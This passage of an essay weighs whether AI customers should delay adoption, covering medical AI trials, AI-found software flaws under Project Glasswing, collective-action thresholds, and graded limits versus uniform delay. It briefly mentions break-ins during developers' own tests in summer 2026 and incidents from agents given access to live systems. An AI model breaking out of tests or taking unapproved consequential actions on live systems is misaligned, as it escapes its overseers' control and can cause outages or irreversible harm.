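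Some of those polyps would never have become dangerous, and removing them carries a small risk, so finding more of them doesn't prevent cancer in the same proportion. Even so, a hospital that rejected the tool on safety grounds would need to justify that decision. It could argue that caution produced the evidence, since researchers ran proper trials. Medicine@Brown also describes a sepsis algorithm that its developer overhauled in 2022 after studies found that it missed most cases. A hospital that insisted on evidence would have avoided the sepsis tool and could now adopt the polyp detector. But the argument for caution doesn't justify waiting once there is good evidence.

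Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid for it. They would lose roughly this much by giving it up altogether, before counting any harm their use does to others. Restricting only the most dangerous uses would sacrifice much less.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their example is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A customer can guard against this by writing down, before it delays adoption, what evidence would persuade it to stop waiting.

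### Lessons that come only from use

If every customer waits for evidence of how well AI applications work, some of that evidence will never be produced. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to learn how useful an application is in the real world is to build it and have professionals test it in realistic conditions. Tests before release can miss even faults that seem obvious later. For instance, the developers of Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently didn't expect anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

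This is a good argument for trying AI, but not for everyone trying it everywhere at once. Self-driving cars improved through use over more than two decades. Developers repeatedly drove in somewhat harder conditions, collected data and improved the system, expanding each time only as far as safety allowed.

Customers can also learn from real cases without exposing anyone to the AI's mistakes. A hospital could run a sepsis tool for three months with its alerts hidden from doctors, then count how many confirmed cases the tool caught in time. If there were 250 cases, a tool that missed two thirds would miss about 167, too many to be due to chance. But the hospital wouldn't learn how doctors respond to the alerts. Doctors may start to ignore the alerts, or stop looking for sepsis themselves. To find out, the hospital has to let doctors use the tool, at first alongside its usual checks.

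### AI for defenders

Waiting is especially risky for people who defend software, because attackers can use AI whether or not defenders do. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing received Mythos Preview in April 2026 and use it to look for flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also reported that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had issued over five times as many patches as usual in one release, and that the model had helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

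Anthropic also uses its models to look for flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Repairs have fallen far behind discoveries. The table compares the figures from Anthropic's public dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted in May with those from the dashboard's November update (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
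| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes in Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number fixed had risen by only 15 since early September. The ledger is probably incomplete, since Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixed flaws for the same date and VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic. By either count, maintainers have yet to fix most of the flaws Anthropic has reported.

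The main shortage is of people to check and repair flaws. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It has sent many of the others to maintainers without an outside check, so maintainers must sort real flaws from false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, as Poireault reports. Outside firms had confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports in November had gone directly to maintainers.

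VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger. This is weak evidence, because attackers have less chance to exploit a flaw that is fixed early. The public figures also leave out much of the benefit. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, they exclude flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. AI seems to help defenders most when they control the code and have the staff to repair it.

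Supporters of restraint can accept that defenders need AI now and still limit what it may do. A mistaken report from AI wastes someone's time, but an agent that changes live systems by itself can cause an outage. A security team could let AI search all its code today and require a person to approve each patch. The team would need enough reviewers to keep up, or the backlog of known flaws would grow, as it has in open-source software.

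### Whether one buyer makes a difference

A customer that wants to slow the race may conclude that its own purchases are too small to matter. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) describes the general problem, in which enough people could prevent serious harm by making a certain choice, but no one person's choice seems to make a difference. This is a difficulty for consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) explains that a consequentialist wants to condemn the acts that cause the harm because of what happens when everyone performs them, but seems unable to condemn any single one.

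Kagan and others reply that decisions turn on thresholds. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, quotes a version by Alastair Norcross about eating chicken. Suppose each chicken eater eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry reduces production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken. Someone who gives it up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing such a group and sparing 250,000 chickens a year. The expected effect is

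(1/10,000) × 250,000 = 25 chickens a year,

which is exactly what that person would have eaten. If this is right, a buyer who will almost certainly change nothing still has as much reason to act as if each purchase counted directly.

Budolfson objects that people often know enough about a market to see that a threshold is out of reach. Suppose a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 5,000 more the next month only if he sold over 18,000. A customer who reasoned like Norcross would put the chance of triggering the larger print run at 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of buying a shirt at one extra shirt printed. But the real chance is close to zero, because sales never come near 18,000. The expected effect depends on how far demand is from the nearest threshold and how much slack the supply chain has between the buyer and the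 producer.

AI developers have plenty of slack because other customers or their own researchers can use the capacity that a cautious buyer leaves free, and because they commit to data centres well in advance. A small drop in orders is therefore unlikely to change their plans. Budolfson makes a similar point about ranchers, who tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford and accept whatever price they get.

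Even if losing one buyer had the full average effect, that effect would be tiny. Under the earlier assumptions about leakage and revenue, losing a customer that pays $1 million a year would slow Anthropic's development by about two minutes a year.

One buyer can matter much more when it asks for a particular safeguard, because the threshold may be close and the buyer may know where it is. Suppose a developer will pay for an independent test once customers who together pay it $10 million a year ask for one, and customers who pay $9.5 million already have. Budolfson's reasoning supports a request from another customer that pays $1 million a year, since that customer knows its request would tip the decision. A trade association could collect such requests and publish the running total. The objection also does not apply to customers who hold back to protect themselves or the people they serve.

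### Whether high-stakes adoption is slow anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think that customers are mostly cautious already where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave little need to urge caution. With colleagues, they listed about 50 ways organizations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as estimating the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise, and to regulation. They expect adoption to remain slow in high-stakes uses.

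Generative AI has spread quickly, but many people use it lightly and firms often use it narrowly. Stanford HAI's figures for 2026 show that it reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, brings together surveys in which 62 per cent of people used generative AI in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users, or about 16 per cent of everyone, used it every day. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of American firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

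Medicine is a harder test for Narayanan and Kapoor, because high-stakes adoption seems to be slow where someone has to approve it but can be quick where no one does. Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm Than Good?* cites a March 2026 survey in which a third of Americans reported asking AI medical questions. Some of those questions are surely serious, though many may be trivial. A hospital has to satisfy itself, and sometimes a regulator, before it uses a diagnostic tool, while a patient can ask a chatbot about chest pains immediately. Companies can also give agents access to live systems without outside approval, and the surveys described earlier suggest that about three in ten large users of agents have had an incident with some consequence.

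Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it. If so, caution by customers would matter more than caution by developers. The break-ins of summer 2026 are evidence against this, because they happened during developers' own tests, before any customer was involved.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds unless a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Amodei thinks that AI is already speeding up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their tests. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was about well-specified tasks, so agents may be getting much better at those while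 still failing at open-ended research.

### The same delay for every use, or different limits

A customer could delay every use of AI by a year, or set limits according to how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. The table compares these policies for an online shop that wants AI to write product descriptions and a hospital that wants AI to warn of sepsis.

| | Product descriptions | Sepsis warnings |
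|---|---|---|
| Likely serious mistake | A customer orders the wrong size | A patient dies of an untreated infection |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, with a correction and a refund | No |
| Result of a year's delay | The shop loses a year's savings and avoids a few refunds | Patients avoid a bad tool, or miss out on a good one, for a year |
| Graded limits | Start now and check a sample | Run the tool silently, then alongside the usual checks |

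The year's delay is too long for the shop, and it doesn't require the hospital to test the tool. If the hospital switched on a tool like Epic's after 12 months without checking it, its patients would face the same danger as before. Under graded limits, the hospital would also keep checking the tool after adopting it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality advises institutions to compare a tool's performance in practice with the vendor's figures and to give frontline staff a way to flag worrying results.

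Severity and reversibility don't always go together. A bank's agent that wrongly froze a thousand accounts would cause serious trouble, but the bank could unfreeze most of them within hours. An agent that published the address of one person in hiding might do irreversible harm. The bank needs a quick way to stop its agent and reverse its actions, whereas an agent that doesn't need secret addresses should never have access to them.

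Human approval works best if a customer saves it for actions that are both serious and hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve everything, approval usually turns into a rubber stamp, or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. They suggest instead using audits, monitoring, and automatic circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit.

Uniform delay is easy to enforce, and nobody can get round it by labelling a dangerous use as harmless. It also suits buyers who can't test AI systems themselves, such as the teachers who would have had to judge most uses under New York's draft policy.

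A uniform delay also withholds more money from developers than graded limits do. Graded limits can protect the hospital's patients, but they let most low-stakes use continue, so developers earn nearly as much as before. A customer that also wants to discourage developers from racing would have to set conditions on how they train and test their models, and apply those conditions as strictly to low-stakes uses such as product descriptions as to the sepsis tool.
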